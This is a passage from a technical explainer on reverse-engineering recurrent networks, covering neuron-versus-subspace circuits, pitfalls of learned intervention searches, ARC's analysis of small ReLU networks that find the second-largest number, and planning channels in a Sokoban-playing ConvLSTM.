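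Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for transformers in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared circuits built from neurons in the MLP layers, the feedforward layers between attention steps, with circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. The neuron circuits were as small as the feature circuits. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

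To get that result, the researchers had to measure each MLP neuron just after its nonlinear function, because circuits built from the layer's output were about 100 times larger. They also needed a better scoring method than integrated gradients, which still made the learned features look somewhat more compact than the neurons. A researcher who finds no small set of important units should therefore try another scoring method before concluding that units are the wrong parts to analyze.

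Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work well because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which favors aligning variables with individual neurons. The same reasoning could apply to GRUs, since tanh and the gates also act on each unit separately, but the study did not test GRUs. Suppose a variable is the sum of units A and B, and A's update gate stays near 1 while B's falls to 0. The network then keeps A's share of the variable and overwrites B's, which the subspace alone does not explain. A subspace can show what a network stores, but the diagram must also include the individual units to explain how the gates keep or change it.

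### Signs that it is time to switch

The cases suggest the following choices.

| What the researcher finds | Part to try |
|---|---|
| Overwriting units changes the output as their labels predict | units or groups of units |
| Update gates close sharply, at different times for different units | groups of units |
| Units track a variable, but copying them doesn't transfer it | a subspace |
| Most units vary, but a few directions account for most of the variation | a subspace or a line of fixed points |
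| All update gates close gradually together, and subspace searches fail | magnitudes |

The network's size is another clue, because a 64-unit GRU has too few units to give each of the repeat task's 270 combinations of token and position its own orthogonal direction.

Copying a single unit may fail only because a backup unit holds the same variable, so in a small GRU the researcher can first try copying increasingly large groups of units. If the copy works only when the group includes nearly all the units, it makes sense to search for a subspace next.

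### Matches that the network does not use

A search that learns what to copy may find an intervention that works for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a non-recurrent network of three units. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output, unit 2 is always 0 but has an output weight of 2, and unit 3 copies the input and has an output weight of 1, so only unit 3 carries the input to the output.

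With input 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With input 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. The researcher then copies the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally from the second run into the first. This raises the sum of the two units from 1 to 3 and divides the increase equally between them, which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is (2 × 1) + 1 = 3, the same as if the researcher had copied unit 3, because the intervention has activated a connection that the network never uses.

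One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeat the copy. Here only unit 2 remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1, which shows that the match was false.

More flexible searches carry a greater risk of finding an algorithm that the network does not implement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. If different inputs always produce different hidden states, a powerful enough map can in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm itself. In their experiments on completing a sentence with the right name, such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights.

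The proof doesn't apply to searches limited to rotations. The onion edit is also restricted, since it has a fixed formula and did poorly on some networks. With blank inputs during output, it succeeded on only 41% of trials in 64-unit networks. A researcher can still run the same search on an untrained GRU of the same size. A high score there would mean that the score comes from the search rather than from anything the network learned.

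The training objective can also exaggerate a match. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that copying a learned part of a language model's state often moved the output further than copying the whole state. The effects of parts at right angles add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so if the whole state moves a score by 2 and the learned part moves it by 3, the remaining parts must move it by about -1. Searches that reward ever larger effects favor learned parts that move the output more than the whole state does. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess.

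Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned copy with a copy of the whole state, which requires no learning. This reference is especially convenient in a single-layer GRU, because after a complete copy the network continues exactly as the source run would with the same later inputs. The comparison needs the readout scores as well as the percentage of correct answers, because an answer can be correct even when the copy overshoots. The counting task partly guards against this, since overshooting the count would make the network produce too many tokens and fail the trial.

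## ReLU networks that find the second-largest number

A researcher can avoid the risks of a learned search by deriving the description of a network directly from its weights. The networks in *AlgZoo* are small enough to make this worth trying. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, released this collection of trained recurrent networks and transformers, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for full explanations. ARC argues that explaining a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain a language model with billions. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and one with 432 has not been fully explained despite substantial effort.

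ARC has spent most of its time on plain recurrent networks (not GRUs) that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 0.4, 1.5, 0.7, 1.1, the correct output is position 4.

### The update rule without gates

```
hidden state:   h_t = ReLU(W_hh h_{t-1} + W_hi x_t),   starting from h_0 = 0
scores:         W_oh h_n
```

Here x_t is the number at step t, n is the sequence length, and ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. The readout gives each position a score, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden units has d input weights, d² recurrent weights, n × d readout weights and no biases. ARC wanted to explain the accuracy of three of these networks on random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

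| Hidden units | Numbers in a sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

These networks are easier to analyze because they have no gates. Each unit can directly influence another by only one route, so a circuit diagram can show the connection as a single weighted arrow. A 16-unit network has 256 recurrent connections, compared with 768 in a GRU of the same size. Hidden values also never multiply one another, so the network reduces to linear equations once a researcher knows which units are above 0 at each step. A GRU can't be divided into linear cases this way because its gates vary continuously.

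ReLU also lets researchers rescale a unit without changing the network's answers. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by 5 makes its value five times as large, and dividing all the weights out of it by 5 cancels the effect. ARC used this to set the input weights of the two-unit network to +1 and -1, which makes the other weights easier to compare. The same rescaling would change a GRU's answers, because tanh(5a) is not 5 × tanh(a).

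Storing a number is harder without an update gate, however, because the recurrent weights must write it again at every step.

### Two units and six linear pieces

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. After rescaling, the trained weights have the following pattern.

```
W_hi = ( +1 )     W_hh = ( -p    q )     W_oh = ( +   - )
       ( -1 )            (  u   -v )            ( -   + )

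p and v are positive and at most 1;  q and u are at least 1
```

ARC set all these weights to +1 or -1 by hand to build a version that is always right. After two steps, its unit 1 holds ReLU(x2 - x1) and its unit 2 holds ReLU(x1 - x2). For the sequence 0.7, 1.2, the two values are 0.5 and 0. The readout then gives position 1 a score of 0.5 and position 2 a score of -0.5, so the network correctly chooses position 1.

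To find out how often the trained version is wrong, let Δ be the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1. The network is right if Δ is positive when x1 is larger and negative when x2 is larger. The signs in W_oh mean that Δ = B × (unit 2) - A × (unit 1), where A and B are positive. Substituting the update rule into this formula gives six cases.

| x1 | x2 | Units above 0 at step 2 | Δ |
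|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above u·x1 | unit 1 | A(p·x1 - x2) |
| positive | between p·x1 and u·x1 | both | (Ap + Bu)·x1 - (A + B)·x2 |
| positive | below p·x1 | unit 2 | B(u·x1 - x2) |
| negative | above v·x1 | unit 1 | A(q·x1 - x2) |
| negative | between q·x1 and v·x1 | both | (Aq + Bv)·x1 - (A + B)·x2 |
| negative | below q·x1 | unit 2 | B(v·x1 - x2) |

The network makes no mistakes when only one unit is above 0. In the top row, for example, x2 is greater than u·x1, and u is at least 1, so x2 is the larger number. Since x2 is also greater than p·x1, Δ is negative, which is correct. The other three single-unit rows work the same way.

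The network can make errors only when both units are above 0. In that case, its answer changes exactly at x1 = x2 only if the coefficients of x1 and x2 are equal. In the trained network, they agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11), and the error rate follows from this figure.

1. On a graph with x1 along the horizontal axis and x2 along the vertical axis, the correct boundary is the line x2 = x1, which has a slope of 1. The slope of the network's boundary differs from 1 by about 1/2,048.
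2. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope turns a line through half as many radians, so the two boundaries are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart.
3. There is one such gap where both numbers are positive and another where both are negative, which makes 1/2,048 of a radian in total.
4. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The share of pairs that fall in the gaps is therefore 1/2,048 divided by the full circle, 2π, or about 1 in 13,000.

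The error rate that ARC measured by running the network is very close to this.

### Comparing an estimate with sampling

ARC calls a figure such as 1 in 13,000 a mechanistic estimate because researchers deduce it from the weights instead of measuring it on a sample of runs. In ARC's view, explaining why a trained network performs well amounts to making a good estimate of this kind. A researcher who has analysed nothing can still make a bad one, such as an accuracy of 10% for a network that chooses among 10 positions.

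ARC judges an estimate partly by comparing its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, running it on N random sequences gives an estimate with a mean squared error of p(1 - p)/N. For the two-unit network, sampling would need tens of thousands of sequences to match the deduced figure, which took a handful of operations to compute.

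Knowing a network's structure can save much more when the event of interest is rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. Estimating its probability directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

Sampling is much harder to beat on the 16-unit network. One run takes about 2,600 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 26 million, which is very little for a modern computer. That many runs reduces the typical error to 0.2 percentage points. Even a single random run has a smaller expected squared error than the uninformed estimate of 10%.

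### Counting surprises

ARC's stricter standard, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much unexplained coincidence remains in an explanation. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds 1 bit, and finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2^11 adds 11. The total includes the surprise in the explanation's own checks and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation.

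For the two-unit network, almost no surprise remains at the end, because the calculation is nearly exact. The checks account for the whole total.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 single-unit cases | 4 |
| Agreement of the coefficients in the 2 cases where both units are above 0 | 22 |
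| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the units adds nothing to the total, because it would have worked for any weights. The total could probably be a little lower, about 36 bits, because in the single-unit cases the coefficients differ only by p, q, u or v, so the third check repeats the second.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. Training had to find a network whose coefficients nearly match, which is an unlikely outcome, so ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The storage size of the weights sets only a loose upper limit on the optimisation, which would be 320 bits for the two-unit network at 32 bits per weight.

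The standard penalises explanations that only list cases. Suppose a researcher reports that a network answered 1,000 test sequences correctly. If, beforehand, each answer had an even chance of being right, the penalty is 1,000 bits. The researcher can't reduce it by arguing that the early successes made the later ones likely, because that would be inferring from samples. A later overview by an ARC researcher describes the rule behind mechanistic estimates as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

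### Four units and approximate symmetry

The two-unit argument checks every linear piece, which soon becomes impractical for larger networks and longer sequences. At step 1, only the sign of the first number determines which units are above 0, so there are two patterns. At each later step, d units allow up to 2^d patterns. Multiplying across steps gives a limit of 8 patterns for the two-unit network, of which 6 occur. The limit is 512 for four units and three numbers, and about 4 × 10^43 for 16 units and ten numbers. Many of these patterns can't occur, but ARC expects the number of pieces to grow exponentially with sequence length. Checking each one would then take far more bits than the weights contain.

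The hand-built two-unit network has a symmetry that halves the number of cases to check. Swapping the units and flipping the signs of both inputs leaves the input and recurrent weights unchanged and flips the sign of Δ, so the three cases with a negative x1 follow from the three with a positive x1. The trained network has approximately the same symmetry if p is close to v, q is close to u, and A is close to B.

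In the three-number task, the second-largest number is the middle one, and it stays in the middle when all three numbers change sign. A network could use this symmetry with pairs of mirrored units.

ARC shortened its analysis of the four-unit network by using several approximate symmetries in the weights. Treating two similar parts as identical saves operations and the bits that separate checks would need, but it reduces accuracy because the parts differ slightly. ARC produced two estimates that use different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling.

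An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC added random noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. ARC is less sure that its explanation is complete by the standard of surprise accounting, and says only that it more or less has a full understanding. But the analysis helped ARC build a better four-unit network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

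### Sixteen units: starting from units 2 and 4

For the 16-unit network, ARC looked for a small group of units whose behavior it could work out without knowing the rest. Units 2 and 4 form such a group because they receive strong recurrent connections only from themselves and each other, although they send signals elsewhere. After rescaling and rounding, their update rules are as follows, where u2 and u4 are the old values and x is the latest number.

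```
new u2 = ReLU(u2 + u4)
new u4 = ReLU(x - u2 - u4)
```

The sum u2 + u4 turns out to be the largest number so far. The proof uses the identity

```
ReLU(a - b) = max(a, b) - b
```

which holds because both sides equal a - b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. Let m stand for the old sum u2 + u4.

1. The new u2 is m, since m is never negative.
2. The new u4 is ReLU(x - m), which the identity turns into max(x, m) - m.
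3. The new sum is m + max(x, m) - m, which is max(x, m).

The sum starts at 0, and each step replaces it with the larger of itself and the latest number, so it is a running maximum that never falls below 0. Unit 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. At the next step, unit 2 takes the value of the sum, so the network keeps the maximum without an update gate.

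Neither unit could be labeled accurately on its own. Unit 4 is 0 at most steps in a long sequence and might look unimportant, but without it unit 2 would receive no signal of a new maximum.

### Adding units 6, 7 and 1

After solving the first group of units, ARC extended the diagram by looking for units whose strong recurrent inputs all came from units it had already explained. Units 6 and 7 depend only on units 2 and 4, and unit 1 depends only on units 2, 4, 6 and 7.

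```
new u6 = ReLU(u2 - x)
new u7 = ReLU(u2 + u4 - x)
new u1 = ReLU(u2 + u4 + u6 - u7 - x)
```

Unit 7 subtracts the latest number from the running maximum, so it is 0 whenever the latest number is the largest so far. Unit 6 subtracts the latest number from the old value of unit 2, which is the running maximum before it includes the number just before the latest one.

Unit 1 leaves out the number two places before the latest one. Its rule can be simplified in steps. Before the update, u2 + u4 is the running maximum, and u7 is the running maximum minus the last number to arrive. Subtracting u7 from u2 + u4 gives that last number, and adding u6 then gives the maximum with the second-to-last number left out. That number is two places back once the new x arrives.

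The following table traces the five units through the sequence 0.4, 1.5, 0.7, 1.1, using the rounded weights.

| Step | Number | u2 | u4 | u2 + u4 | u6 | u7 | u1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last row is enough to identify the second-largest number. Unit 7 is 0.4, so some earlier number is larger than 1.1. Unit 1 is 0, so no number except possibly the one two places back is larger than 1.1. That number, 1.5, must be the only larger one, so 1.1 is the second-largest.

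ARC calls the largest number that remains after omitting one number from a sequence a leave-one-out maximum. A sequence of ten different positive numbers has ten of these maxima. Nine equal the largest number, and the one that omits the largest number equals the second-largest, which is why these maxima suit the task.

Growing a diagram from a nearly isolated group should also work for GRUs, but a researcher has to check three matrices instead of one. A group of GRU units is isolated only if its update gates, reset gates and candidates all lack strong connections from outside the group. The search runs in the opposite direction from the trace of the hand-built GRU, which started at the readout and worked backwards. Starting from an isolated group is useful when many units feed the readout, but the researcher doesn't know at first whether the output uses that group.

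### What the five units leave out

The solved units account for 80 of the 256 recurrent weights, including all those that ARC rounded to 0. With their five input weights, they account for 85 of the network's 432 parameters, or about 20%. Another 176 recurrent weights lead into the other 11 units, and 160 weights connect the hidden units to the scores.

ARC gives three reasons why it could not continue the same way. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, so none of the remaining units depends only on units already explained. Most of the trained units have no known counterpart in an algorithm that solves the whole task. Finally, the rounding errors grow as the diagram expands to include more complicated units.

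Rounding the weights in a circuit diagram can hide mistakes the network makes, because the network rewrites its memory at every step and small errors build up. Suppose the weights into unit 2 were 0.98 and the diagram rounded them to 1. In the network, a maximum of 1.5 at the first step would shrink to about 1.25 after nine more steps, and a later 1.3 could be treated as a new maximum.

Because of these gaps, ARC can't derive the 95.3% figure, so it calls the account incomplete. The five unit descriptions may be correct, but they don't show how often the network is wrong. ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine features like these with the symmetry-based case analysis of the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand.

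This is a demanding definition of an explanation, and it differs from the aim of a readable circuit diagram, because an algorithm could estimate accuracy very well through calculations that no person could follow. ARC describes its broader programme as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### A hand-built network with 22 units

ARC extended the pattern in units 6, 7 and 1 to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It uses 22 hidden units and reaches 99% accuracy. This shows that the features are enough for a good solution, so the partial diagram points to a workable algorithm.

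The hand-built network doesn't show that the trained network runs the same algorithm. It has 726 parameters and six more hidden units than the trained one, so the two can't match unit for unit. The trained network might compute some of the ten features, combine several in one unit, or use another method for part of the task.

The trained network is also less accurate, with an error rate of 4.7% compared with about 1% for the hand-built one. Even if the trained network failed on every sequence the hand-built one gets wrong, about 3.7 percentage points of its error would still need another explanation.

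Some of the hand-built network's errors may come from its features, because every maximum includes 0. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, the second-largest is negative, but the leave-one-out maximum that should equal it is 0. This happens in about 1.1% of random sequences (11/1,024).

### Attempts by readers

ARC challenged others to find a mechanistic estimate for the 16-unit network that does as well as random sampling with the same amount of compute. A good method should also work on the collection's five other networks of the same design, so it can't depend on the peculiarities of one set of weights. Several replies to the post went beyond ARC's own description of the network.

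One reader fitted the total recurrent input to each of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula that uses only the largest number so far (M), the second-largest so far (S), and the number of steps since M arrived (δ).

```
recurrent input to a unit ≈ a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)
```

The coefficients a and b differ from unit to unit. The fit had an R² of 0.992, though R² was closer to 0.95 for some subsets of the data.

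ARC's rounded weights imply a formula of exactly this form for three of the four units. The table shows what each unit should receive, assuming at least one positive number has arrived.

| Unit | M is the latest number | M arrived one step earlier | M is older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | M | M | M |
| 6 | max(S, 0) | M | M |
| 1 | M | max(S, 0) | M |

Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the maximum, in which case the second-largest takes its place. A fit to the network's activity agrees with a derivation from its weights, which supports both. The fit also suggests that unit 8, which is not among ARC's five, belongs to the same family.

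The reader acknowledged that this explanation was far from complete. It was not yet clear how the weights produce all the coefficients, how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, or what ten of the other units do. R² is also measured on observed runs, so even a high value can't serve as a mechanistic estimate.

Another set of comments reported that almost every ablation reduced accuracy dramatically. Ablation therefore gives less guidance here than in the LSTM language model, where only two units stood out. The result does rule out finishing the diagram by labeling most of the 11 unexplained units as unused.

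When the commenter set every number except the two largest to 0, the network's accuracy rose to 100% and its units' behaviour became easier to interpret. The network seemed to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. The commenter provisionally sorted the units into comparators, "wave" units, "bridge" units and three special cases (units 2, 4 and 9).

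Further analysis in the discussion described how the readout might find the position. After the two large numbers arrive, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the readout converts its angle into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size separates sequences in which the largest number came first from those in which it came second. Someone replied asking for a mechanistic estimate based on this account, and noted that its correlations would have to be derived from the weights rather than observed.

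The next attempt came closer to that goal by using fixed patterns of active units, meaning those above 0. Once the two large numbers have arrived, the set of active units at each later step is quite stable. If a researcher knows this set in advance, the calculation has three stages.

1. For each step, set the rows of W_hh that belong to inactive units to 0. ReLU then has no further effect, and the step becomes an ordinary matrix multiplication.
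2. Multiply the matrices for all the remaining steps together, which gives a single matrix from the arrival of the later large number to the end of the sequence.
3. Multiply by the readout weights to obtain the ten scores.

Each pair of positions that the largest and second-largest numbers can occupy has its own combined matrix. This makes 90 matrices, far fewer than the number of possible patterns of active units. The matrices also have a simple structure. Three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes before the second-largest, and one direction accounts for 87% to 93% when it comes after.

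The simplified formula cannot explain the network's errors, because it includes only the two largest numbers and the network makes no mistakes when the others are 0. The errors on ordinary sequences must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, perhaps because they change which units are active or add small amounts to the stored values. An accuracy estimate based on these matrices alone would be close to 100%, not 95.3%. A researcher could extend the analysis by restoring the third-largest number and measuring how often it changes which units are active.

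### Estimates for networks without training

The challenge appears to remain open. In its later overview, ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. ARC calls continued failure on simple examples a serious warning sign for this part of the programme.

Progress has been easier on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of untrained feedforward networks without running them. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. It doesn't settle the case of the 16-unit network, which is narrow, recurrent and trained, and whose accuracy depends on structure learned in training.

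ARC followed this work with a public contest and announced a prize pool of at least $100,000. The contest also uses random feedforward networks. AIcrowd, the platform that runs it with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". It also notes that the existing methods for random networks break down as the number of layers grows. Depth is a problem for recurrent networks too, because each step of a sequence acts as another layer.

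## Sorting many hidden units into groups in a Sokoban player and a navigation network

ARC worked out what its five units do from individual weights, which would take far too long in a network with thousands of hidden units. Researchers can instead sort the units into groups and explain each group, as Lee and colleagues did when they sorted a GRU's units into four roles. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network is a convolutional relative of the LSTM with 9,600 hidden units.

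### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with boxes and target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to push every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push, such as into a corner without a target, can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game a popular test of planning.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for placing a box on a target, and lost 1 for removing one and 0.1 for every step. It had no simulator for trying out moves, so any ability to plan had to develop in its 1.29 million parameters. It solves 99.3% of levels like those it trained on and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set, which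 most of the later tests use.

The hidden state is a stack of 96 grids called channels, 32 in each of three layers. A channel has one hidden unit for every square of the level. The network computes a unit's input from another channel by applying a 3 × 3 table of weights, called a kernel, to that channel's units at the same square and its eight neighbours. It uses the same kernel at every square, so all the units in a channel share the same incoming weights. Researchers can therefore label a whole channel at once, assuming its units do the same job in different places.

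Even so, there are 24,576 kernels between hidden channels, since each of the three layers has four gate calculations, two sources of hidden input and 32 × 32 pairs of channels. The network also runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

To reduce the work, Taufeeque and colleagues tested which parts of the LSTM equations mattered. Replacing the cell values at the start of each step with their averages lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, and doing the same to the forget gates lowered it by 2.7%. When they averaged any other gate, or the hidden values, the network solved no levels. They therefore mostly ignored the cell values and forget gates. This was practical, but the drop from averaging the cell values is too large to dismiss in a complete diagram.

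### Labelling the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by eye as the network played. They first had to correct for shifts, because many channels mark a square one or two places away from the one they represent. Some channels also use negative values where others use positive ones.

| Group | What the channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | squares from which a box will be pushed in one direction | 20 |
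| Agent movement | squares from which the player will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | the next move, at the player's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | the next move, across the whole grid | 4 |
| Entity | targets, and sometimes boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | no clear pattern | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels, which hold the plan. For example, if a box-down channel is active at a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed down.

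Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions, so the network needs to store more than one direction per square. It does this with short-term channels, which predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, which predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. A long-term channel holds the second push while the first push suppresses the corresponding short-term channel. Once the first push is over, the suppression ends and the second push enters the short-term channel.

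To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's values from 17 features, five describing the current position and 12 describing future moves. For box-movement channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 66% with all the features and 21% with only the current position, which shows that these channels reflect future moves.

The unlabelled channels are less clearly a separate group. Adding future moves raised their correlation from 16% to 40%, compared with a rise from 23% to 48% for the combined-path channels. Many unlabelled channels probably also carry some information about the plan, so the choice between "combined path" and "no label" is partly a matter of judgement.

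### One box and two routes

The plan grows from both ends. The sketch below is a constructed example with a box at a1 and a target at c3. It leaves out the surrounding floor and the player, who stands just above the box.

```
      a    b    c
1    box   .    .
2     .    .    .
3     .    .  target
```

The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The network's mechanisms would handle it as follows.

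1. **Start.** Kernels that read the image activate the box-down and box-right channels at a1. They also activate box-right at b3 and box-down at c2, the two squares from which one push would reach the target.
2. **Extend.** Plan extension kernels copy activity to the next square along the same direction. Working forwards from the box, they add "down" at a2 and "right" at b1. Working backwards from the target, they add "right" at a3 and "down" at c1. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so plans tend to continue straight until something blocks them.
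3. **Stop.** The image and the entity channels send negative input at walls and targets, which prevents a route from running past them.
4. **Choose.** Both routes are now complete, and they conflict at a1, where "down" and "right" are both active. The short-term box channels for different directions inhibit one another, while each reinforces itself. The self-reinforcement is slightly stronger for "down", so "down" wins an otherwise equal contest.
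5. **Move.** Another kernel copies "down" from a1 to the agent-down channel one square higher, where the player has to stand to push. The local next-action channel picks out this move, the pooled channel spreads it across the grid, and the final layers turn it into an action.

After the move, the new image shows the box and the player in new positions, and the kernels that read it erase the completed step from the plan.

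Taufeeque and colleagues recorded this kind of contest in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible by the second tick of the first step, and the network had settled on a direction at the box's square by the third tick of the second step.

### Testing the labels

The researchers tested the labels by editing channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the player take a different action. The table compares the results with those of the probes from the 2024 study.

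| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7 |
| Next action, local | 98.9 |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1 |
| Box movement | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 53.2 |
| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5 |
| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7 |

The scoring is generous, because an edit counted as a success if it worked for any of the alternative directions. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues reported 82.5% for the box probe when scored this way, but only 49.3% when they averaged over the alternatives. The box channels also outperformed the box probe by so little that the error ranges overlap. The agent-movement channels did much better than the corresponding probe, and their score would probably have been higher if the researchers had excluded moments when the player was pushing a box, since the box channels control those moves.

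In a second test, the researchers checked which channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They erased a group's stored values and let the network recompute them from the latest image and the other channels. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

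These figures support the claim that the path channels are the main long-term store, but they don't show that the other channels are unimportant. The eight next-action channels belong to the group with the small drop, although editing them changes the move almost every time. The network can recompute their values within a step, so erasing the old ones does little harm. The 21 unlabelled channels are in the same group and have no separate figure, so it is unclear how much of the 10.5% is due to them.

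### Testing the kernels and the negative values

Editing channels can confirm what they represent, but testing the algorithm also requires changing the connections. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to 0. Both routes then stayed active, whereas in the intact network one quickly suppressed the other. This is direct evidence of competition between the routes, but it comes from one specially built level and doesn't show how many ordinary levels depend on these kernels.

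The competition also changed an earlier conclusion. In 2024, the researchers used probes to look for signs that the network held several plans at once and chose between them. They found none and suggested, with low confidence, that it did not search in this way. But the kernels showed both the rival plans and the mechanism that selects one.

The researchers also tested how the network handles dead ends. On a 20 × 20 level, the plan grew backwards from the target to a junction, continued straight, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. Negative activity at that wall spread back along the route and weakened it until the other branch at the junction took over. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned a push through the wall.

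They repeated this test on 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a plan lost more than half its activity right after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to negative values with other causes, such as competition between directions, which they did not filter out. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for pruning in short-term channels is weak until someone separates the causes.

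Two further experiments used the diagram to predict new behaviour. If the network selects whichever route connects first, it should sometimes select a longer one. The researchers started it with two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and it selected the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it selected the shorter. This suggests that the network usually selects short routes because they connect sooner, not because it stores a measure of length.

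The second experiment dealt with large levels, where plans fade as they grow. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the hidden-state update kernels by 1.2 strengthened the plans enough for the network to solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. A larger factor could leave a plan stuck in a loop.

The mechanisms don't seem to be specific to one set of starting weights. An automatic version of the labelling method found 28 to 36 planning channels and similar extension kernels in each of four other networks with the same design. Most of the networks also showed the same pattern of competition. The automatic labels are rougher than the manual ones, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 73.7% for box and agent channels on the original network.

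### Why the account is partial

Taufeeque and colleagues call their reverse-engineering partial, partly because 21 channels remain unlabelled. They also list two kinds of behaviour that the algorithm doesn't explain. First, the player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first. This saves steps, but the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. Second, small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, can change which plan the network follows.

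Both gaps concern how the network coordinates the whole solution. The known mechanisms mostly explain how it finds a route from one box to one target. In a level with four boxes, the boxes must also be moved in a workable order, because a poor order can block the remaining ones. The diagram therefore can't predict which medium-difficulty levels the network will fail to solve.

### Band and grid units in a navigation network

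A recurrent network without convolution has no channels, so researchers have to group its units by their behaviour. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) grouped units this way in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, using a network trained to track its location by adding up its own movements, a task called path integration.

Chu and colleagues began by sorting the units by their receptive fields, the locations where each unit is active. Band units are active along parallel stripes, while grid units are active at points that form a hexagonal lattice. The names come from neuroscience, where grid cells are a well-known cell type in rodent brains. They then pruned the connections between groups to trace the flow of information. They found that velocity first reaches the band units, that band and grid units together update the position, and that the grid units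 supply the output.

Dorrell and Whittington's review of the field, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), explains how this pathway works. The network splits two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems. For each direction, a set of band units forms a ring attractor, which is like the line attractor in the sentiment networks but with its ends joined. The active place on the ring moves as the agent moves in that direction, and returns to its starting point after the agent has travelled a fixed distance.

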